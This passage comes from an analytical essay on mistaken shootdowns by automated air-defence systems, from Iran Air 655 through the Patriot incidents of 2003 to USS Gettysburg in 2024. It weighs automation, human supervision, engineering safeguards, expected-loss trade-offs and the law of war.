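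Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the investigation that neither mistake was decisive. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have stayed classified as "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way because it was flying towards the ship and did not answer repeated warnings. An attacker could have used a civilian code, flown in an air corridor or approached at that altitude.

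If Crowe was right, almost nothing the crew could have learned in the time available would have saved the airliner. In that case, the main cause was the category, which worked like an overly broad engagement rule. Under it, the crew treated an unknown aircraft as hostile until somebody proved otherwise, and time ran out first. Crowe had an institutional interest in defending the captain, and he blamed Iran principally for the deaths, though Ding places Vincennes inside Iranian territorial waters at the time. But his argument is a good reason not to assume that a correct altitude report would have prevented the shootdown.

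### Would more automation have saved the airliner?

The case for more automation is that in 1988 the computer had the right altitude while four people got it wrong. Software that compares successive altitude readings isn't affected by panic or by the expectation of an F-14. A rule could have flagged any track that was climbing from an airport, inside an air corridor and sending a civilian code, and blocked a launch until someone overrode it. Aegis crews already use similar rules to identify airliners.

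However, the software could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to do that. A program would have had to rely on the same ambiguous clues as Rogers, and an enemy who knew about a rule protecting climbing aircraft could exploit it. Automating the decision to fire would not necessarily have helped either. A system programmed to fire on sea-skimming missiles would not have fired on an airliner at 13,000 feet, but one programmed to fire on unidentified aircraft that approached the ship and ignored warnings could have shot it down.

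A simple indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, a much more modest piece of automation, would have dealt with the misread altitude. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, wanted the display to include one in the mid-1970s. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. He told Ding he ended up "literally screaming" at his boss about it, but Aegis entered service without the indicator.

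Operators therefore had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, working in their heads, on scratch pads or with a calculator. If an aircraft is at 12,000 feet and fifteen seconds later is at 12,500 feet, it is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute. The arithmetic is easy at a desk, but in a gun battle an operator has to remember the first reading, note the time, and be sure that both readings belong to the same aircraft.

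After the shootdown, Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large display. Software would then have supplied the information, and the captain would still have made the decision. In the laboratory, software errors did less damage under this arrangement. By Crowe's own reasoning, the change might not have altered what Rogers did, although it would have removed one of his reasons for firing.

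### The Tornado, March 2003

On Vincennes, the crew misread correct data. The Patriot crew in Kuwait read its display correctly, and the display was wrong.

The Patriot battery's main job was to protect ground troops from Iraqi ballistic missiles. It could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent when its flight path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight towards them. The crew sent a friend-or-foe query, received no answer and launched a missile, which killed both airmen instantly.

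The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered models from all over the world. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the Army should have based them on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a loss of power that set off no cockpit warning. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that every coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a transponder without power presumably couldn't have answered in either mode.

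The crew also had nobody to consult who had a fuller picture of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about one minute to decide. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that their battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, says three minutes passed between the system classifying the Tornado as a missile and the aircraft's destruction. The interceptor's flight accounts for only part of the difference. The crew may have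 spent some of the remaining time making their checks, but neither source explains it.

The simplest check would have been to wait. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed. But waiting is safe only if the track is an aircraft, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

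US Central Command found no negligence and said the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command officials emphasised the failed transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot's criteria, rules, training, isolation and identification procedures. The system made the initial mistake, and both inquiries agreed that the crew, acting on it, launched the missile.

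### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before a Patriot fired. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the batteries stayed in automatic mode, but their crews put the launchers on standby. The system could then select a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot from the late 1970s and led the Army's research into crew vigilance after the shootdowns.

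On 2 April 2003, two F/A-18s were returning from central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare. He did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found an F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

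Central Command's summary describes the launch differently. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the summary found that two batteries and the command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, and that the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The article does not mention standby launchers or a misunderstood order.

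The accounts may describe the same event. Hawley calls the tactical director's words "tantamount to an order to engage", and a short official summary could easily have reported them as an order to launch. His version is more specific, and he studied the case for the Army. But he wrote it fourteen years later, in an essay arguing that the Army had misused automation. Settling the matter would require Central Command's own text.

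If Hawley is right, this is the clearest case so far of an automated weapon going beyond an order. The officer ordered readiness and intended to decide later whether to fire, but the weapon launched. A similar misunderstanding occurred over "arm and tune" on USS Saratoga in 1992, though there a sailor still had to press a button. Here, the misunderstanding also grew out of the standby safeguard. Standby gave commanders their second look, but it meant that a command that sounds like preparation also gave permission to fire.

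The false missile still needs an explanation under both accounts. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference. According to Ding, Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that resembled ballistic missiles. Such ghost tracks would help explain why the two batteries agreed. Central Command found that this agreement made everyone more confident.

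Agreement between batteries deserves less confidence if they could be wrong for the same reason. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles during the 2003 Iraq war. Suppose, for illustration, that a battery recognises every real missile but mistakes one sortie in 1,000 for a missile. It would report 9 real missiles and 41 false ones, so only 18 per cent of its reports would be correct.

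If a second battery made the same mistake as rarely as the first, and independently of it, the two would agree on a false missile only about 0.04 times in the whole war, and a report from both would be correct more than 99 per cent of the time. If the same interference always misled both batteries, a report from both would still be correct only 18 per cent of the time. The operators treated the two reports as independent, but both may have come from the same interference.

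### Hawley's diagnosis

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked in an email how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thought the question came too late. He believed the Army had trusted the Patriot naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it, so the shootdowns were "incidents waiting to happen".

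Hawley traces the problem to the automatic mode's origins in Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly craft fly that high, and a defender in a nuclear war would accept large risks. The Patriot works lower down, among airliners and allied jets. Its algorithms were what he calls "brittle", meaning they coped badly with unusual or ambiguous tracks, and automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it advised operators against using that mode.

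The 1991 Gulf War changed this attitude. Engagements with Iraqi Scud missiles were too fast and complicated for a person to direct step by step, so crews switched to automatic mode. Experts still dispute how many Scuds they hit, but the Army was pleased with the Patriot. It then reduced crews' training and experience while relying more on automatic mode. Hawley warned against this in a paper he drafted in 1992. After the 2003 shootdowns, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything".

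The man who says he predicted the accident is not an impartial witness to its causes, but others reached much the same conclusion. The British inquiry criticised the training to trust the system, and the Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In the war, there were instead more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every missile engaged.

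The Army also had reason to doubt the system's ability to recognise friendly aircraft. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that the Army acknowledged in a briefing that too few aircraft had been positively identified in earlier exercises and tests in the region. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed a weakness seen in so many training exercises. Crews thus learned to trust the system even though the Army knew its identification equipment was unreliable.

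"Uncritical trust" still explains only part of what happened. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, since they had little time and little information to justify overruling the system. A sceptical crew facing the Tornado would have needed to check with someone else, and their equipment for doing so was in transit. More distrust would also have increased the risk of failing to engage real missiles. Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. Hawley himself accepts that a saturation attack requires a high degree of automation and that operators can trust a system too little.

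### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a fighter from the carrier it was protecting. The public evidence is a redacted Navy investigation from December 2025. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Seck both describe the investigation in detail.

The carrier USS Harry S. Truman launched strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen at around 5 p.m. on 21 December, according to the investigation's timeline. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The Houthis answered with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defence. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, enough that he called his superiors. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged,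 and observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had landed. Two that were still flying were labelled "unknown".

Other ways of recognising the friendly F/A-18s had failed or were barely working. USS Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The ship's friend-or-foe equipment had several intermittent faults. *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), Defense-Aerospace's compilation of press coverage, cites one account that it broke down an average of 11 times a day. The sailors on watch did not know that the equipment wasn't working.

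A crew that does not know its identification equipment is failing will treat a track's silence as close to proof that it is a missile, when the silence is in fact very weak evidence. If friendly aircraft answer 99 per cent of queries and missiles never answer, silence multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by 100. If the equipment fails half the time, friendly aircraft are silent in about half of all queries, and silence only doubles the odds. The Patriot crew in 2003 was misled in the same way, though the fault was in the aircraft.

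At 11:25 p.m., Gettysburg's crew fired a missile at a Super Hornet they had mistaken for a Houthi anti-ship missile. The jet's two airmen at first assumed the ship was aiming at a drone. When the missile turned towards them, they ejected, and both survived. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second Super Hornet, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

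Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, and a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where an enemy missile was supposed to be. Yet the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Seck. The War Zone reports that the cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop. Both launches came within about a minute, so only an almost immediate order could have protected the second jet. The delay after that endangered anyone still in the air.

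Investigators concluded that Hodges had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning the strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites as a cause a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that sailors on the cruiser did not challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough.

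The Navy relieved Hodges in January 2025. Investigators called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him. In 1988, Crowe had judged Rogers by "what was in his mind at the time" and found that he had no other responsible course. A captain would meet Crowe's standard, but may not meet the later one, if his ship had the right information and his team hadn't given it to him.

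### Too much trust and too little

The four engagements failed in different ways.

| Engagement | What the system showed | What the crew believed | Who fired | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A climbing aircraft of unknown type | A descending F-14 | The captain decided | Correct data unused, poor display |
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | The same | The crew launched | Too much trust, missing identification and communications |
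| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | The same | Disputed: the system, or a crew under orders | False shared picture, confusing controls |
| Two Super Hornets, 2024 | Aircraft labelled "unknown" | Anti-ship missiles | The captain decided | False shared picture, unnoticed equipment faults |

No single instruction about how much to trust the machine would have worked for all of these crews. Trusting it less might have helped the Patriot crews, but the sailors on Vincennes needed to trust its altitude reading more than their own impression. The crew on Gettysburg could safely have believed a friendly reply if they had received one, but should not have drawn any conclusion from the lack of one. Supervisors need to know how reliable each piece of information is at that moment, and none of these crews did.

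Having a person decide whether to fire did not prevent these mistakes. The Patriot operators who launched at the Tornado had the system's symbol and an unanswered identification query, but the Patriot had already used the lack of a reply in its classification. Rogers had several sailors' reports of a descent, which may all have come from one mistake. Another approver at the same console would have had only the same evidence.

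An officer on Vincennes suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. The lawyer on the Truman staff noticed the friendly tracks, and the airmen over the Red Sea knew they were friendly. None of these people controlled the weapon, and their doubts or knowledge did not change the decision of the person who did.

### Decisions made years earlier

Official investigations tend to concentrate on the final minutes. Ding points out that the 153-page report on Vincennes refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. He argues that the Pentagon's way of buying software makes such accidents more likely. In the traditional "waterfall" process, officials write detailed requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its future operators try it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive.

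Jaffe's altitude indicator fits this pattern. He recalled that the Navy's review of the Aegis software requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours. The later tests were not very demanding either. Congress's auditors found that crews could roughly predict the direction, timing and type of the simulated threats. The auditors did their interviews before Vincennes fired, so hindsight did not influence the answers.

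The Patriot had similar problems. Hawley told Ding that an insect landing on one early interface could have changed its settings, and that the Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money. Ding also cites Scharre's finding that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or taught crews about it before a crew shot down the Tornado.

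This explanation is strongest for faults that somebody had already noticed. It is weaker for the ghost tracks behind the F/A-18 shootdown, which Ding concedes would have been hard to discover during development, and it does little to account for the communications equipment that had not reached Kuwait. Ding also has no example of a better-developed weapon system to compare with these. His favourable example is the US Air Force software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers fixed it within 12 hours using feedback from its operators, but its errors could not cause a mistaken missile launch.

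The Gettysburg case offers some newer support. Navy officials told The War Zone that the problem connecting the friend-or-foe equipment with other systems affected ships across the fleet, and that they had worked with contractors to correct the software. Relieving Hodges of command could not have fixed that fault on other ships.

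## Which safeguards keep the outcome within intent?

The most dependable safeguards do not depend on anyone noticing a mistake in the last few seconds, but they are also the least flexible. A rule that stops a gun from firing towards a friendly ship works even if the crew is tired or confused, but it also stops the gun from firing at a missile coming from that direction.

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, distinguishes limits on the weapon, limits on where it operates, and human control during use. The crews who shot down friendly and civilian aircraft in 1988, 2003 and 2024 relied mostly on human judgement at the time.

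### Limits set in advance

A limit on target type restricts a weapon to objects that match a library of approved targets. It stops a missile built to destroy rocket launchers from attacking a bus, unless the bus looks like a launcher to the missile's sensors. The limit didn't protect the Tornado in 2003, because the aircraft's flight path fitted the Patriot's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Tighter criteria might have saved the aircraft, but they would also have excluded any missile the planners hadn't expected.

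Limits on where and how long a weapon can operate matter because the area a moving target could be in grows with time. Work describes an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, in service from the early 1980s, that flew to a ship's estimated position and began searching if it found nothing there. Half an hour after its last sighting, a ship moving at 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the circle is about 2,800 square nautical miles and, if merchant ships are evenly spread, contains four times as many of them. A strict time limit helps protect those ships but makes the missile more likely to run out of time before it finds its target.

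A no-fire sector, such as a ban on firing towards USS Missouri in 1991, limits the directions in which a weapon can fire. The sector has to follow the ship it protects, so the system needs a current and correct track of that ship. A ship two nautical miles away that crosses at 15 knots shifts by about 7 degrees a minute, so it leaves a fixed 10-degree sector initially centred on it in about 42 seconds.

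Designers must also decide whether the crew can override the limit. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how airliner manufacturers differ on this. Airbus uses "hard" limits that stop a pilot from making dangerous manoeuvres, while Boeing uses "soft" limits that warn the pilot but let the pilot override them. A soft no-fire sector would let a crew shoot at a missile that approaches over a friendly ship. But a crew that mistakenly believes it is under attack will probably override a soft limit, so only a hard one protects against the crew acting on that belief.

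Work argues that preset limits can often replace live supervision. In his view, once a person has deliberately begun a lawful attack, the weapon may finish it within its limits. He warns that if every weapon needed someone able to stop it, commanders might go back to unguided weapons, which could harm more bystanders. His argument is an experienced official's judgement, not an experimental finding. It is most convincing for a weapon like the CAPTOR mine, which operated where there were no civilian objects, and least convincing in busy airspace.

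### How Aegis crews write and test their rules

On an Aegis ship, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts the engagement rules before a deployment, based on the ship's expected missions and intelligence about the region. The captain approves the rules, and only the captain may activate them unless the captain has delegated that authority to the tactical action officer in written orders. The rules therefore reflect the intent of someone who will be on board when the system applies them.

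When the ship arrives in its operating area, the crew activates the rules with the weapons disabled and watches for anything that would have made the system fire. This can reveal a rule that looked sensible in port but matches local air traffic, but only if the aircraft in question appear during the test. If a harmless aircraft fits the rule once every ten days on average, a one-day test has about a 10 per cent chance of exposing the problem. For a 95 per cent chance, the crew would have to test for a month.

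The crew disables the weapons with the Fire Inhibit Switch, a hardware control. Unless someone inserts and turns a key, no voltage can reach the circuit that launches a missile. The switch therefore protects against faulty software, a badly written rule or an accidental button press.

Captain Galluch, who had commanded the Aegis destroyer USS Ramage, demonstrated the system's firing settings in a simulator. In the manual setting, his team took less than a minute to target a track and launch. Semi-Auto cut that time by more than half. Even with Auto-Special active, the system could not fire until the tactical action officer turned a key. It then launched within a few seconds, and the officer turned the key back as soon as the missile had left.

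The demonstration suggests that the switch adds very little delay when an officer is standing next to it, expecting a target. In a surprise attack it is one more step, and USS Stark's crew did not even get their gun out of stand-by. *Weapon Posture 1*, an old Navy training slide that cites a tactical note from 1994, describes an intermediate arrangement in which the firing devices are installed and the software may select and engage tracks automatically, but an operator must still act before anything can fire. According to a related slide, *Battle Group Operations*, the fleet in the Gulf region used different postures for aircraft and for submarines, so a ship could be readier against one than the other.

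A safety cut-out can't prevent a launch if crew members disable it because they believe they are supposed to fire. USS Saratoga's missiles had a cut-out in 1992, but according to Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap*, a sailor mistook a drill for a real attack, went to the launcher, set its switches from "inhibit" to "arm" and turned its safety plugs to "operate". The ship had no checklist for confirming that the missiles were safe before an exercise. The Navy has since introduced checklists and standard phrases and upgraded the hardware, but the Naval Safety Command still sees near misses with the same causes.

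### When should a crew use automatic mode?

Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months with no engagement rules active, as long as they were tested and ready. His crew could handle one or two missiles manually. He would want automation if missiles came from several directions while the ten or twelve people on watch were also fighting small boats and launching a helicopter.

Using automatic mode only during saturation attacks limits how long a bad rule can do harm. If the mode is on for ten minutes a day instead of all day, a friendly aircraft that fits the rule and appears at a random time is 144 times less likely to encounter the system in automatic mode. The real benefit is smaller, because friendly aircraft also take off when a raid begins. This safeguard also requires somebody to recognise the raid in time to switch the mode on.

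The decision to fire depends on how bad each mistake would be. If wrongly firing costs $W$, wrongly holding fire costs $M$ and the track is a real attack with probability $p$, the expected loss from firing is $(1-p)W$ and the expected loss from holding fire is $pM$. Firing is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

If $W$ is the 290 deaths on Iran Air 655 and $M$ is the 37 on USS Stark, the threshold for firing is 290/327, or about 0.89. A captain who is 80 per cent sure that a track is an attacker should then hold fire.

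The threshold depends heavily on those two numbers. If a close-in gun would stop half of the missiles that the captain lets through, $M$ falls to 18.5 and the threshold rises to 0.94. If a hit would kill 300 sailors, the threshold falls to 0.49. If $M$ is 37 but the harmless aircraft would be a fighter carrying two people rather than an airliner, the threshold is only 0.05. A rule based only on the number of deaths would therefore let a ship fire at its own side's jets on very little evidence.

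The sum also gives equal weight to passengers who had no part in the fighting and sailors who accepted some risk, and it leaves out the possibility that a shootdown starts a wider war. Above all, it needs a good estimate of $p$. The captains of Vincennes and Gettysburg believed they were under attack, and a captain who is wrongly certain of that will fire whatever the threshold is.

Waiting can improve the estimate, but it uses up chances to shoot. In the earlier example, a subsonic missile had about a 3 per cent chance of surviving the ship's shots with no delay, 9 per cent after 30 seconds and 30 per cent after 54 seconds. For illustration, assume that a supervisor catches none of the system's mistakes with no delay, 60 per cent with 30 seconds and 80 per cent with 54 seconds. Assume too that each mistaken engagement the supervisor misses kills 290 people and each missile that gets through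 kills 37. The table gives the expected deaths per track.

| Veto window | 90% of tracks are real attacks | 99% of tracks are real attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 29.9 | 3.9 |
| 30 seconds | 14.6 | 4.5 |
| 54 seconds | 15.8 | 11.6 |

A longer window always reduces deaths from firing on harmless tracks and increases deaths from missiles that get through. When one track in ten is harmless, 30 seconds is the best of the three choices. When only one in a hundred is harmless, firing at once is slightly better. With these numbers, the 30-second window is no longer worthwhile if more than about 98.7 per cent of tracks are real attacks.

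That is the strongest argument for using automatic mode only in a raid, when most of the tracks that fit the rules are probably missiles. But the table makes the longer windows look better than they are, because a supervisor with time to intervene will also stop some correct engagements. If supervisors stop 5 per cent of correct engagements, each of the longer windows adds another one or two deaths per track.

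### Aborting a missile in flight

A ship can avoid part of this trade-off by launching at once and letting the supervisor abort the missile in flight. A missile averaging 900 metres a second takes 22 seconds to reach a track 20 km away, which gives the supervisor that much more time without delaying the launch. For a track 5 km away, the supervisor gains less than 6 seconds. A gun doesn't allow this, because nobody can recall rounds already in the air.

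Galluch's team also demonstrated how to abort a missile in flight. After an automatic launch, he ordered the abort, someone pressed a button, and the simulated missile destroyed itself a few seconds later. In a real engagement, the crew would lose the missile and the time it had taken, and debris would fall.

It is unclear whether an abort saved the second Super Hornet that USS Gettysburg fired at in December 2024. Soon afterwards, Fox News reported that the Navy was looking into whether the cruiser had switched off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile "deactivated before impact", but not whether anyone on the ship caused it. The jet's crew told investigators that they saw the motor burn out before the missile passed behind them. This doesn't settle the question, because a missile can keep flying towards its target after its motor stops.

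An abort also requires someone to realise the mistake and give the order quickly. In the Gettysburg accident, nobody gave the order to stop for almost five minutes, far longer than a missile takes to reach a nearby aircraft.

### Showing the operator what comes next

Before the F/A-18 shootdown in April 2003, the Patriot's tactical director ordered the launchers to ready, apparently unaware that the system would then fire by itself. A display that read "will fire at this track as soon as a launcher is ready" would have shown him this at a glance before he gave the order, so he would not have had to reconstruct the combination of settings from memory.

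When a supervisor has only a few seconds, seeing the system's next action matters more than seeing the evidence behind it, though both are useful. The display also needs to show how long remains before the system acts. When eight tracks arrive together, it needs to show which one the system will engage first, or the supervisor will have to read the next action for all eight.

The display can make supervision harder if it shows too much. Kahn and colleagues describe Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The pilots received stall warnings, but they also received so many other alerts that they struggled to understand what was happening. Puscas sees a similar danger in dashboards meant to explain how artificial intelligence reached a conclusion. These dashboards can help a person decide how far to trust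 the system, but they also complicate the interaction, which can weaken control.

More warnings don't necessarily solve inattention, either. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles because its driver-assistance controls might not prevent misuse. It added more prominent alerts and further checks. Four months later, the American road-safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update. Kahn and colleagues say the update's effectiveness was still unclear. Drivers have far more practice with cars than most supervisors have with live engagements, so navies can't assume that an extra alarm will work better for them.

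A display can also fail because the right information never reaches it. According to the Station HYPO blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an operator on Gettysburg correctly identified one of the jets from its radar emissions. He apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer system. The claim needs confirmation from a stronger source. If it is true, a spoken warning would have been an easy safeguard, as long as someone in the noisy room was listening.

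Weather data can also help a crew estimate its radar's range on a given day, and so how much time it would have to decide. Air bends radar waves by different amounts on different days, so a ship may detect a low missile much earlier or later than the standard calculation predicts. CIMSEC, a maritime security publisher, argues that American ships entered the Red Sea fight without tools that the Navy had finalised years earlier for measuring these effects.

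### What happens when a link fails

Safeguards depend on the ship's communications links with aircraft and other ships, and on its link with a missile in flight. Losing the first kind of link affects the safeguards differently from losing the second.

| Safeguard | After a link fails | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target type, area and duration | Still work, because the weapon carries them | Expert judgement and simple geometry |
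| No-fire sector | Works if the ship's own radar tracks the friendly unit, but may point the wrong way if the position came from another unit | Geometry and the Missouri accident |
| Automatic mode only under saturation | Still works, but the crew may misjudge the raid | Expert judgement |
| Firing cut-out | Still works, because the switch is on the ship | Its design and a demonstration |
| In-flight abort | Fails if the command can't reach the missile | A simulator demonstration |
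| Display of the next action | Works on the ship, but may show out-of-date identities | Accident reports and related laboratory work |

Work explains that a data link could have let a person check the targets of LOCAAS, an American search missile that never entered service. The link would also have added cost and new vulnerabilities. An enemy who can jam the link can take away the supervisor's veto when it is needed. Designers therefore have to decide whether a missile that loses its link should abandon the attack, which makes jamming a defence against it, or continue without human supervision.

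Missiles that home on radar energy reflected from the target, such as the Seasparrow, are a partial exception. The ship should be able to make such a missile lose its target by switching off the radar beam, even if it can't send the missile a command.

### The Patriot after 2003

In 2003, the Patriot's operators could choose among a few modes, but designers had written the rules behind those modes years earlier. A 22-year-old second lieutenant, fresh from training, decided to engage the Tornado. Galluch had eighteen years' experience and had served on three other Aegis ships before he took command of Ramage. Patriot and Aegis could do much the same things automatically, so they differed mainly in who set the rules and who was allowed to use them.

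Kahn and colleagues report that, under Army guidance from 2002, crews were to treat automatic engagement as the default. They also report criticism that training consisted of "rote drills" rather than practice in judgement. Some of the mistaken engagements happened in semi-automatic mode, where an operator confirmed a track that the system had misidentified. Switching off automatic mode would not have stopped those operators from confirming the misidentified tracks.

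In 2005, the Defense Science Board concluded that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews's summary of its findings. The board also criticised the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the failure to combine data from different sensors. Operators with more authority but the same poor information about the aircraft overhead would probably have made many of the same mistakes.

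Hawley's three-year study of crew vigilance for the Army aimed to improve training, procedures and the system's design. He later described how the Army judges Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, so a harder training course makes a commander look worse. Better software can't remove this obstacle. He thought crews were practising in a "sham environment" that let them believe they were good. Aegis crews at sea, by contrast, use their equipment every day and get constant feedback.

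Realistic tests of a Patriot battalion need simulators that can present it with many tracks at once, including friendly aircraft. DOT&E reported that the Army tested a later version of the software with its users between May 2012 and January 2013. A test like this shows whether crews can operate the new software. To show that crews would shoot down fewer friendly aircraft with it, the test would also need enough ambiguous tracks and a comparison with the old version.

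The Aegis practice of running the rules with the weapons disabled would have worked well for the Patriot. Crews could have used every coalition aircraft that passed near a battery to test the system's criteria, recording how often a returning jet matched those for an anti-radiation missile before anyone relied on the system to identify one.

### How reliable has Aegis been?

For nearly thirty years after Vincennes, no Aegis ship had a comparable accident, although the Navy kept such ships at sea all over the world. Admirers of the Aegis approach treat this as evidence that a military organisation can run a dangerous automated system with very few accidents. But the ships seldom had to fire at anything, which weakens that evidence. For example, a crew that made the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time would still have about a 12 per cent chance of making twenty correct decisions in a row.

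The Red Sea campaign was a harder test. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times by the end of 2024, according to a chart in the Gettysburg investigation that Seck describes. During that campaign, the cruiser Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets in about a minute. One accident in a campaign of this size may be a low rate, but it shows that Aegis crews had not stopped making the kind of mistake the Vincennes crew made.

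The Gettysburg accident is weaker evidence about the engagement rules, because the captain decided to fire. Aegis's careful treatment of automatic mode may be as good as its supporters claim, but that care didn't extend to an engagement directed by people, even though the Navy had long taught crews to doubt their equipment. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual that warns that friend-or-foe equipment may well be working improperly. It advises crews to send aircraft to look at an unanswered contact, but to assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short. The watch on Gettysburg did not know that the equipment was failing, so the advice to send aircraft was little help.

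The Navy has spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis faults and started 15 training initiatives since the accident, officials told The War Zone in December 2025. More than 30 of its surface ships had taken part in the fighting, and officials said software problems had posed some risk to their crews. The spending and the number of initiatives measure effort, but evidence of better results would be a lower rate of mistaken engagements in demanding exercises that include the same kinds of equipment failure Gettysburg had.

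Training may help, since the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did, although training may not have been the only cause. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators of four accidents in the same strike group found inadequate training and poor performance by crews and commanders. One strike group official told them he had wanted a joint practice voyage of more than two days, because the ships never had a chance to find out what didn't work and try something else.

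Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, blamed himself for not assessing how much risk had built up across the strike group. A crew can guard against this by restricting its permission to fire as equipment fails. For example, when the friend-or-foe system goes down, the captain could require a voice check with the carrier before engaging a single unidentified track near its landing path. The check would delay the response to a real missile by several seconds, and it would require a working radio.

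## What do law and military policy require?

The law of war has no special rules for weapons in automatic mode. Its duties fall on people, mainly those who plan an attack or decide to launch it. A captain who activates a weapon that will select its own targets must therefore meet most of those duties before anyone knows what the targets will be.

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party, though both accept its basic rules as customary law that binds every state. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so a ship's defensive fire at an enemy is legally an attack.

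### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction means that armed forces may attack only combatants and military objectives, such as an incoming anti-ship missile. Because the gun fires at whatever meets its criteria, the commander needs good grounds for thinking that only military objects will meet them in that place while the gun is in automatic mode. Criteria covering any low, fast track that doesn't answer an identification query could be lawful in mid-ocean but unlawful beside the approach to a civilian airport.

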